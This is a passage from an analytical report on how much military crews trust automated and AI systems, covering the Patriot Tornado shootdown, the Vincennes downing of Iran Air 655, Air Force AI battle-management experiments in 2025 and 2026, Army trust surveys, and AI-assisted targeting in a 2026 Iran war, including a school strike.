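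Hawley blamed the whole organisation. He wrote that after 1991 the Army cut training and put less experienced people in the crews, while expecting them to trust Patriot without question. Training rewarded "rote drills", so a crew could qualify by carrying out a procedure correctly without learning when the computer was likely to be wrong. Hawley had warned Army developers about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that he was right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training. None of the three published accounts includes a measurement of how much the crews trusted Patriot before they fired.

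A crew could be right about the system on average and still be badly wrong about a particular track. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, so friendly aircraft nearly always passed safely. By Hawley's count, 9 of Patriot's 11 engagements were of real missiles. A crew that knew this record in advance would put *p* at 82 per cent and fire. However, all 9 were ballistic missiles, and the only "anti-radiation missile" that Patriot engaged was the Tornado. The crew needed what Lee and See called specificity, which here meant trusting the computer's ballistic-missile label more than its anti-radiation label.

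### Flight 655

USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combination of radar, computers and missiles that could track many targets at once. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to do that.

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Within about three minutes, an operator on the ship saw an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and attributed it to the airliner.

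The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traced this mistake to a setting on his IFF equipment. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but the range at which the equipment received signals did not follow the plane. For almost 90 seconds he left the range set to the airport, where the equipment could pick up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computer recorded only a civilian code from Flight 655.

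One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, crew members began to report that it was descending towards the ship. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later.

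The computer's tapes show that Flight 655 climbed throughout. The table compares them with altitudes that three different crew members later remembered.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10, as the missiles left | 12,950 | 7,800 |

These memories are not a reliable guide to what the crew saw before firing. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell toward the sea, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. The investigators thought one supervisor had remembered that figure but placed it too early in the sequence of events. The ship's recorder did not cover the internal channel on which people remembered hearing "descending", so the evidence for those reports comes from testimony.

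### How a climbing aircraft "descended"

The investigators brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, whose main explanation was "scenario fulfilment". The petty officer who made most of the reports had become convinced that an F-14 was attacking. Under stress, he may have unconsciously made the figures fit the attack he expected. The investigators also suggested that he may have made a more ordinary mistake, either calling out only the distance, which was falling and which listeners took for altitude, or mixing up the two numbers on his screen.

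*The Fog of War*, a Navy history by Samuel Cox (2018), gives another explanation. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that another American ship, USS *Sides*, was using for it. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy jet far away. Cox writes that when Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet, which was descending at 450 knots, instead of the airliner.

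The official investigation found that no two aircraft had shared a track number, but its timeline gives Cox some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator on the *Vincennes* briefly selected the distant track 4474, which was flying at 448 knots. Another crew member later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 380. If Cox is right, the crew believed the computer rather than ignoring it, but the data they relied on described a different aircraft from the one they meant to check.

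Whatever the cause, few people could have caught the mistake. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. He relied on an officer who was both advising him on air threats and handling radio reports to headquarters. That officer had the correct altitude on the console in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and that he had known those people to be reliable.

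The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the computer's information.

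### Whom did they trust?

In the Tornado shootdown, the Patriot crew plausibly trusted the machine too much, which looks like automation bias. There is little support for the claim that the *Vincennes* crew trusted Aegis too little, because nobody testified to distrusting it. Rogers trusted the officer beside him, who trusted his colleagues.

People outside the *Vincennes* trusted Aegis a good deal. The captain of USS *Sides* could see the aircraft climbing and judged it to be an airliner, according to Cox, but kept quiet because he assumed the *Vincennes* had the better picture. The admiral who approved the engagement by radio did so partly out of confidence in Aegis. Both men had reason to trust the equipment, but they received the crew's interpretation of its data, and neither could know that the crew's reports no longer matched that data.

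Danger did little to correct any of this, because the Patriot and *Vincennes* crews would have suffered if they had wrongly held fire, while other people would die if they wrongly fired. An F-16 pilot, by contrast, suffers from both kinds of error. Rogers did take the risk of wrongly firing seriously enough to wait past the 20-mile mark. But Iraq had mistakenly attacked USS *Stark* the year before, and the gunboats and the warnings of an Iranian attack that weekend kept the threat to his own ship on his mind.

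### What Sheridan's attributes would have predicted

No one asked either crew to rate Sheridan's seven attributes, so the table's entries on whether each attribute should have raised or lowered trust are inferences from the investigations.

| Attribute | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Raised: the Army thought 1991 had proved it | Raised: radar and computer worked very well |
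| Usefulness | Raised: people could not stop ballistic missiles unaided | Mixed: tracked far away, but could not identify an airliner |
| Robustness | Lowered: logic for missile attack, in a sky full of friendly aircraft | Lowered: identification tools designed for the open ocean |
| Understandability | Lowered: crews had little training in questioning a label | Mixed: exact figures, but a changed track number |
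| Explication of intent | Lowered: "ready" led to an unexpected launch | Little effect: people decided whether to fire |
| Familiarity | Mixed: many drills, few false alarms | Mixed: long training, but no combat |
| Dependence | Raised: the battery had poor communications | Lowered: Rogers had colleagues' reports |

The attributes don't clearly predict whether either crew would trust its system, because Sheridan left the users of each system to decide how much each attribute counts. The list predicts that the Patriot crew would trust their system if reliability and dependence count most, but that they would not trust it if robustness and understandability do. Because the list can fit both outcomes, neither outcome gives it much support.

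Sheridan's later distinction between trustworthiness and trust is more useful. Patriot was not very robust in Iraq, but the crews had learned to trust it anyway, partly because they had seldom practised cases where it was wrong. On the *Vincennes*, the altitude data were trustworthy but did not help Rogers, because nobody put the figure where he would see it.

### Can one explain the disasters without trust?

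Perhaps time pressure, training and poor interfaces fully explain both disasters, and "trust" is only another name for the result. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both to earlier flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software.

The F/A-18 is the easiest case for this view because one can explain it without mentioning anyone's trust in the computer. Interference created a false track, and an officer gave an order without realising what it would do in automatic mode.

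The *Los Angeles Times*' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the *Vincennes* crew had a year of Aegis training but had never been in battle before. They were in a gunfight, one gun had jammed, and a hard turn had thrown books and equipment around the control room. Less than half a minute passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Still, Crist pointed out that the air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude with a quick look at his console, so lack of time doesn't fully explain why he didn't. The adviser said he had no reason to doubt his colleagues, which does explain it, although he said this to an inquiry that was examining his conduct.

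The Tornado shootdown is the strongest evidence that a crew fired because it trusted a machine. Even so, a crew that had practised firing at a certain symbol might do so out of habit, whether or not it trusted the computer. Inferring trust from the launch alone and then using that trust to explain the launch would be circular. The British inquiry partly avoids this problem because it had separate evidence that training encouraged trust. But it does not show how much the training affected this crew's trust, or whether a more sceptical crew would have held fire for the full minute.

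Later experience also suggests that changing crews' trust is not enough, because crews who know that a system can be wrong still need enough skill to recognise when it is. After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right and taught trainees to question its classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. He gave no figures, so it is unclear whether the incidents had become rarer.

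Trust seems to have contributed to the Tornado's loss and to the unchecked altitude reports, but it combined with other causes in both cases. Training taught the Patriot crews to trust the system. The gunfight and the *Vincennes*'s displays made it easier for officers to accept a colleague's word than to check the altitude themselves. Better displays or more time might have saved Flight 655 even if the crew's trust had been the same.

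### What the services changed

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for every shot. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile could hit before permission arrived. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but it could have replaced misuse of the system with disuse. Similar limits were still in place in 2017.

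The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. It did not make the training much longer, and normal rotation still moved people on before they became expert. The Defense Science Board had called for displays and software that would give operators more control, for safe corridors for returning aircraft, and for repairs to the encrypted IFF, which had also performed poorly in exercises. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits warn of every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations.

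The *Vincennes* investigators recommended letting the large screens show altitude, making the IFF set follow the selected aircraft, and including simulated airliners in crew training. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy disciplined no one, and Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

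## AI battle management with serving personnel: exercises and surveys, 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force and Army have tried out newer AI tools with serving personnel in exercises, where it is easier to ask people how far they trust their equipment. Nobody asked the Patriot and *Vincennes* crews this before they fired. In Las Vegas, air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, have planned simulated battles with and without AI. Army researchers have followed soldiers through exercises with armed drones and robots. The Air Force has published a good deal about the speed of its tools but very little about trust in them. The Army researchers used a questionnaire to measure trust but later came to doubt it.

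### Three sprints in Las Vegas

The Air Force calls its experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and each sprint addresses one. For about two weeks, programmers from several companies and one military team write software for that decision, while battle managers test it and tell them what is wrong.

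The first sprint concerned how a crew should respond to something it has detected. The software listed the actions that were possible, permitted and desirable, which could include a rescue or a resupply as well as an attack. Battle managers first fought a simulated battle without the software and then similar ones with it, according to the official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025).

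In the second sprint, the software chose the best available weapon for each target. In the third, it had to produce whole courses of action. A plan for a bomber, for example, might also need refuelling aircraft, a cyber attack and something to suppress the enemy's air defences, all at the right times.

| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | American and Canadian | American | American, British and Canadian |
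| Teams writing software | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Speed | Average decision time cut to about a seventh | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes by hand |
| Errors | Similar to people's | Similar to people's | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
| Published evidence of trust | Anecdotes about confidence | Anecdotes about confidence | Quotations from one operator |

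The operators in DASH 1 always worked without the software first and then with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but probably not a seven-fold change in speed.

The published speeds for DASH 2 don't agree. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* put the time for a recommendation at under ten seconds. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster than people. But an operator said that the job took about ten minutes by hand, which would make a ten-second recommendation sixty times faster. Major General Robert Claude reported that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI ten in about eight seconds, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) worked out as a 400-fold difference per plan.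 Some of these figures may measure how long the software took to produce an answer, and others how long the crew took to reach a decision, which matters more to a commander.

Claude added that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suited the weather, and subtle mistakes are harder for a supervisor to catch. This is compatible with Henley's report that the software was about as accurate as people, since people made mistakes too.

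The quantity of output makes checking even harder. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is too many for any crew to look at. The software ranked the options, so operators could concentrate on the top few, but only by relying on the ranking.

They also lacked some of the knowledge they needed to check it. The scenario included Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons, and Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' equipment. He thought this was a reason to want the software, because it could suggest options he would never have considered. He is probably right, but his lack of training also makes those options the hardest for him to judge.

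### Ninety-seven per cent against 48

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reported that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans in DASH 3 were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made by hand. The gap between an average tool and an average crew was presumably smaller, because this comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance.

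Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people forgot or misremembered. The data were unclassified approximations of the figures the operators normally use. The company with the best tool had also reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, so its staff contributed to the 97 per cent result. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

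The simulation could not fully represent weather either. Organisers announced its effects themselves, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. One of the mistakes Claude described in DASH 2 involved weather, so a high score in DASH 3 is weak evidence that the software had stopped making that kind of mistake.

Claude expected people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. Whether checking helps depends on how good the software is and on what the operator does after rejecting a plan. Suppose she catches two-thirds of the invalid plans and wrongly rejects one valid plan in 20. She can replace a rejected plan with her own, which has a 48 per cent chance of being valid, or ask the software for another and accept it unchecked. The table shows how many valid plans she ends up with out of 100.

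| Tool's share of valid plans | She accepts everything | She replaces rejected plans by hand | She asks the tool for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 78 | 83 |
| 97% | 97 | 95 | 99 |

The operator's checking improves the results with the weaker tool, however she replaces the plans she rejects. With the better tool, replacing them by hand makes the results slightly worse, because she rejects more good plans than bad ones and her own are valid less than half the time. So requiring a person to check every plan doesn't guarantee better results. The last column also assumes that a new plan is as likely to be valid as any other. If the tool has no information about the weather, it may repeat its mistake, and then an operator who knows about the storm should plan for it herself.

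### Trust without a measurement

Henley wrote that trust in AI "steadily increased" during DASH 3. The evidence comes from one participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic. She found that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions", which gave her a starting point and increased her trust. Her reaction seems sensible, and other operators may well have shared it, but one person's account in an official release can't show how common it was.

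The evidence from the earlier sprints is thinner. After DASH 1, Henley mentioned anecdotal signs that the tools improved operators' confidence in their decisions. This isn't quite the same as trusting the software, since an operator can be confident in a decision because she checked the software's work carefully. In DASH 2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and DefenseScoop reported that these made battle managers more confident. This is what one would expect from Sheridan's list of attributes, which includes understandability. But nobody reported whether the reasons raised confidence more when the ranking was right than when it was wrong.

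The sprints are a poor test of trust by Miller's requirements, mainly because the stakes were low. No aircraft took off on any of these plans, and none of the accounts mentions a penalty for accepting a bad one. A battle manager who accepted one might have been embarrassed in front of her colleagues or a visiting general. She knew much better than a student at a simulated dairy how much harm a bad plan could do in a war, but she also knew that she wasn't in one. Her use of the software also doesn't show that she would have chosen it, since she had come to Las Vegas to try it.

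The sprints had an advantage over most laboratory studies, because several teams brought tools of differing quality and assessors scored the output. If operators had rated their trust in each tool they used and had been free to plan by hand, the Air Force could have checked whether operators trusted and used the better tools more. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on workload and on how people and software worked together in DASH 2, but Henley reported no trust ratings for any round.

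Nguyen's account suggests that trust does not have to come before use. She used the software while she was still sceptical, because the exercise required it, and came to trust it afterwards. F-16 pilots also came to trust their automatic recovery system after they had begun using it.

### Three tools behind one screen

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three functions in an experiment called MASH. One program proposed what to do about a target, a second chose the weapons, and a third built a plan around them. Space Force guardians took part alongside airmen. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes them as expert evaluators whose job was to probe the software's logic and report its limitations to the developers sitting behind them.

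Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the software they could do five or six in that time. This is one officer's estimate, and his team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that analysis was continuing but that early trends showed much faster decisions. Neither account gives an error rate or a measure of trust.

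The error rate matters more here than in the single-function sprints because mistakes can accumulate. If three programs are each right 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and any error spoils the plan, only 73 per cent of plans will be sound. If each is right 97 per cent of the time, about one plan in 11 will still be bad.

In each simulation, the three programs came from different companies, but the operators saw the same interface whichever were running. This saves them from learning several systems, but it may make it harder to tell which program is at fault. In the simulated smart home described earlier, one failing component reduced trust in all the components when they shared a voice, and something similar could happen when three programs share a screen. The Air Force also wants to be able to replace a program when a better one appears. Better programs should make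 the system more trustworthy, but an operator who has spent months learning when the old program goes wrong will have to start again.

Another DASH sprint followed in July 2026, with a Space Force guardian leading a mixed crew. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reported that researchers had analysed the demands on the operators, and quoted one researcher as concluding that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's attention. She gave no figures for speed, errors or trust. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Such problems are more like war, but they will make it harder to judge whether a plan is valid, and therefore whether an operator is right to trust the software.

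### Agents, permissions and seconds

The tools in these experiments made recommendations, but in September 2026 people in and around the Air Force were discussing agents, AI programs that can carry out a series of steps themselves. Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force's plans depend on the answer, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

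Training can change what an operator expects an agent to do, while doctrine (the service's guidance on how to fight) and permissions determine what she may or must hand over to it, whatever she expects. A rule that lets an agent assign missiles might make her more comfortable by moving some of the responsibility to whoever wrote the rule, so her comfort would not be evidence that the agent chooses well.

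Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons for use against drones, argued that an airman must be able to trust the system when many drones arrive and leave only seconds to respond (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). The officer in charge needs to know that the energy weapon will work so that she can save her scarce interceptors. If 50 drones are coming and she has 20 interceptors, she can't fire one every time she doubts the energy weapon, and disuse of that weapon could lose the base.

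Hiatt sells weapons, but his argument is good within limits. He called the weapon's performance a matter of physics. Physics can establish that a beam will disable a drone at a certain range, but not that the software will aim it at hostile drones and spare friendly ones. In 2003, Patriot's missiles worked, but the system aimed them at the wrong targets.

He expected people to work inside the decision loop at first, and later to start the process and then stay outside it. At that point, the crew's trust would matter mainly when they switched the system on, as with Auto-GCAS. The panellists conceded that building trust is difficult while the industry is still working out its AI policies. They also argued that the military has to prepare for enemy agents that are fast, reckless and less closely supervised, which is a reason to use agents whether or not airmen trust them.

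Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, wanted to build trust through leadership, culture and risk management rather than technical transparency alone, according to MeriTalk, because he believed AI systems were becoming more powerful and less explainable. If he is right, operators will be less able to base their trust on what Sheridan called understandability, and will depend more on a system's record of performance or their superiors' assurances.

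### Can pilots learn trust in a simulator?

Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, has argued for using simulations and exercises to build up a record with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said in July 2026 (quoted in Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). That basis would include experience in the field as well as in the simulator.

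Shephard Media's *US Air Force admits more work needed on acceptance of AI-piloted aircraft* predicted that fighter pilots would need much more convincing before they would even train with an AI-piloted wingman, let alone fight beside one. If pilots can only learn to trust the aircraft by flying with it, a simulator lets them start before they are willing to fly with a real one. It can also show them failures too dangerous to stage in the air.

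It is doubtful whether that trust would survive combat, partly because a simulator contains only the difficulties its designers thought of and could program. Suppose an uncrewed wingman completes 300 simulated missions without a failure. If combat were just like the simulator, a pilot could be fairly sure that it would fail on fewer than 1 per cent of missions. But if one combat mission in ten involves a kind of jamming that the simulator leaves out, and the aircraft fails on half of those, it will fail on at least 5 per cent of combat missions. Another 300 simulated successes would not reveal this.

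Danger may also change how pilots act on their trust. In Berlin, people checked their aid more on the high virtual ramp. Similarly, a pilot could trust her autonomous wingman as much as she did in the simulator and still watch it more closely under fire. That might be wise, but if she watched it closely enough, she would lose much of the benefit of having it.

Training can also lead operators to trust the real system too much, as drills may have done with the Patriot crews. Kendall's proposal is therefore safest if the simulated aircraft fails about as often as the real one, and in roughly the same ways. The Air Force can't know how often or in what ways the real aircraft fails until it has flown a good deal, which is one reason for the exercises.

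### Soldiers, body cameras and broken drones

Army researchers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey have tried to connect real exercises with simulation. Their laboratory is part of a Defense Department effort, begun in 2023, to measure calibrated trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work with 114 soldiers at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
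|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks |
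| Engineering event | 23 | Used the robot and AI planning tools in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones or fired the robot's gun |

For the mock battles, the researchers lived alongside the soldiers for a month. They clipped cameras to the operators' uniforms, fixed audio recorders to operators and commanders, and filmed the planning, the fighting and the reviews afterwards. Eleven members of one platoon filled in trust questionnaires before and after training, and again after missions with their platoon and with the whole company. The researchers could compare what soldiers reported with what they did, and see when either changed.

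They then built a virtual version using terrain and scenarios from the table-top exercise, and included the difficulties and errors that operators and machines had met there and in the mock battles. The researchers can give every soldier the same simulated failure in the same place, whereas a drone in the field may fail only once, for whoever is controlling it. They can also measure performance and reliance as well as reported trust. This answers part of the objection to Kendall's proposal, because the simulated failures come from real equipment. However, the simulation still lacks real danger and can include only failures that someone has already seen.

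The stakes were somewhat higher at the live-fire event because there were real weapons on the range. The event also came closer to Miller's requirement that researchers vary how well the machine works, because the soldiers used the drones in three groups with differing levels of success. But the exercise ended early, after all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues called the loss of the drones important evidence about soldiers' trust. The loss is certainly evidence about the drones' trustworthiness, but it doesn't establish whether the soldiers' trust fell as far as it should have. The researchers were still analysing their data.

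Existing trust scales were based mostly on civilians or young personnel with little experience of soldiering, so the researchers wrote new questions with help from West Point, the Army's officer academy. The questions asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly fire.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. One group concerned whether the machine worked and followed the plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth was hard to interpret, because favourable questions about trust counted against it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust". Some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. There were also only 67 soldiers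 at the three events that supplied the answers, a small sample for this kind of analysis.

The researchers deserve credit for publishing this. It also means that even a large rise in soldiers' scores would be hard to interpret, since a soldier might rate the robot higher because it had stopped breaking down, yet trust it no more than before to tell friend from enemy.

### The operator, the commander and the organisation

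The Air Force and Army studies mostly concern the person at the controls. Balis and O'Neill (2022) argued for a broader view of trust in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. In their view, operators and commanders have to trust the purpose for which the military uses an AI system, the data that go into it, how it processes them and the results. They thought that trust at the level of the organisation, meaning the structures, culture and leadership within which people make decisions, was the hardest to achieve and arguably the most critical.

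A battle manager at the air-defence post can compare the AI's plan with what she knows about the aircraft. Her commander sees only the options that she passes on. Ohlund described the aim of MASH in similar terms, with computers preparing a menu of choices for the right commander. The commander then has to trust both the software and the battle manager's judgement of it, and has less evidence about either. Captain Rogers was in a similar position on the *Vincennes*. Henley's accounts of the DASH and MASH experiments don't report whether any commander accepted or rejected a plan on a battle manager's recommendation.

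The organisation decides whether the post has the software, who trains the crew and who takes the blame. Its members may not mean the same thing by trust. A commentary in War on the Rocks warned that if Pentagon lawyers, political appointees or compliance officers define trust, they will probably ask for explainability and human oversight, and spend money on ensuring that someone can be blamed when things go wrong. The commentary argued that this would keep adoption low. The criticism seems a little unfair, since a crew may reasonably want to know who will answer for a mistaken shot before they hand the decision to a machine.

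Balis and O'Neill held that trust requires risk, but they also wrote that positive expectations of an AI's behaviour may be enough for trust, whatever its intentions. These statements lead to different conclusions about whether an operator in Las Vegas trusted the software. She may well have expected it to produce good plans, but she risked almost nothing by accepting them. An officer who approves the same software for combat risks other people's lives, perhaps without ever having used it.

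Their paper assumes that trust at every level, from operators to the public, is essential if the military is to adopt AI effectively. This claim depends largely on the word "effectively", because organisations can get people to use AI without first establishing that they trust it. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes a poster at the Pentagon in the style of Uncle Sam, with the words "I want YOU to use AI". GenAI.mil, the department's AI service, has reached 1.5 million users. Some of them must trust it, but the figure doesn't measure trust, since it would also include anyone who used the service only because they were told to.

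## AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war: deployment and trust

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used AI from the first day to help choose targets. A bad plan could now kill people, unlike in the Las Vegas experiments. The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest recent case for examining whether people must trust AI before they use it. It is an imperfect test because officials have described the speed of the tools in detail but have published no measurement of how much anyone trusted them.

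### From sensor data to a proposed target

The main tool was the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It puts intelligence, target selection and the choice of weapons on one map-based screen. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the process.

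Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search the images for possible targets, such as a missile launcher, and draw a yellow box around each one. An analyst reviews the label. If a user selects the object as a target, the program ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result.

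Maven also uses Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to summarise documents and look for patterns. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce a new list once damage reports arrive.

People therefore approve at two main points, when they confirm what an object is and when they order the strike. This is roughly level 5 on the scale Sheridan originated, where the computer acts only if a person agrees. Albergotti (2026) explained in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that fixed sites get a longer review. CENTCOM keeps a list of these sites, compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

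In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS concluded that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the comparison doesn't include an error rate. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe the system used in Iran, but they suggest that the military was willing to use Maven while it was less accurate than people at this task. That could have been sensible, since a mediocre detector whose output is checked by an analyst may still find launchers in video that nobody would otherwise have watched.

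### Thirteen thousand targets and a faster warning

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds. Newswav reported that he added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

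Unless accuracy improves, ten times as many strikes will produce ten times as many mistakes. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, 13,000 strikes will hit about 13 wrong targets.

Seck (2026) reported in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, described a different tool to a Senate committee in May. On the first day of the war, his staff realised that Iranian defences were endangering Reaper drones and other aircraft. The intelligence that could warn crews was top secret, and people needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to them. Nine crew members used AI "bots" to convert it to a lower classification and send it to cockpits in two or three seconds. People were "on the loop", supervising the process instead of handling every step.

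"We have data that indicates that we've saved a lot of aircraft," Conley said, but he gave no number. Saves would also be harder to count here than with Auto-GCAS, because counting one requires knowing that, without the warning, the crew would have flown into range and the Iranians would have hit them. Still, the tool plausibly helped, since a mobile launcher can move a long way in 30 minutes.

The crews' use of these warnings is only weak evidence that they trusted the tool. A detour is so minor compared with losing an aircraft that they could have thought poorly of the tool and still followed the warnings. They may not even have known that AI had handled the message.

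The specialists had to trust the bots to pass on secret material without a person handling each item. The team seems to have started using its tool almost at once, whereas F-16 pilots had three years to get used to their recovery system. The specialists may already have trusted similar software, but they can't have had a wartime record to rely on.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that researchers identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

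There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible. A preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were striking an adjacent Iranian base, which had once included the school building. CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, The New York Times (2026) reported. A formal investigation followed, and CENTCOM received its findings in April. But more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). In September, a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

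An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record. American doctrine also includes an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out.

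AI's role in the error is disputed. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, and he argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because a simple internet search could have turned up the school. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) reported that CENTCOM declined to say whether AI had a role.

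In contrast, Bloomberg reported in September that, according to officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, overreliance on AI had contributed to the school strike, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings in a partisan newsletter, but its headline wrongly makes AI the only cause. CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

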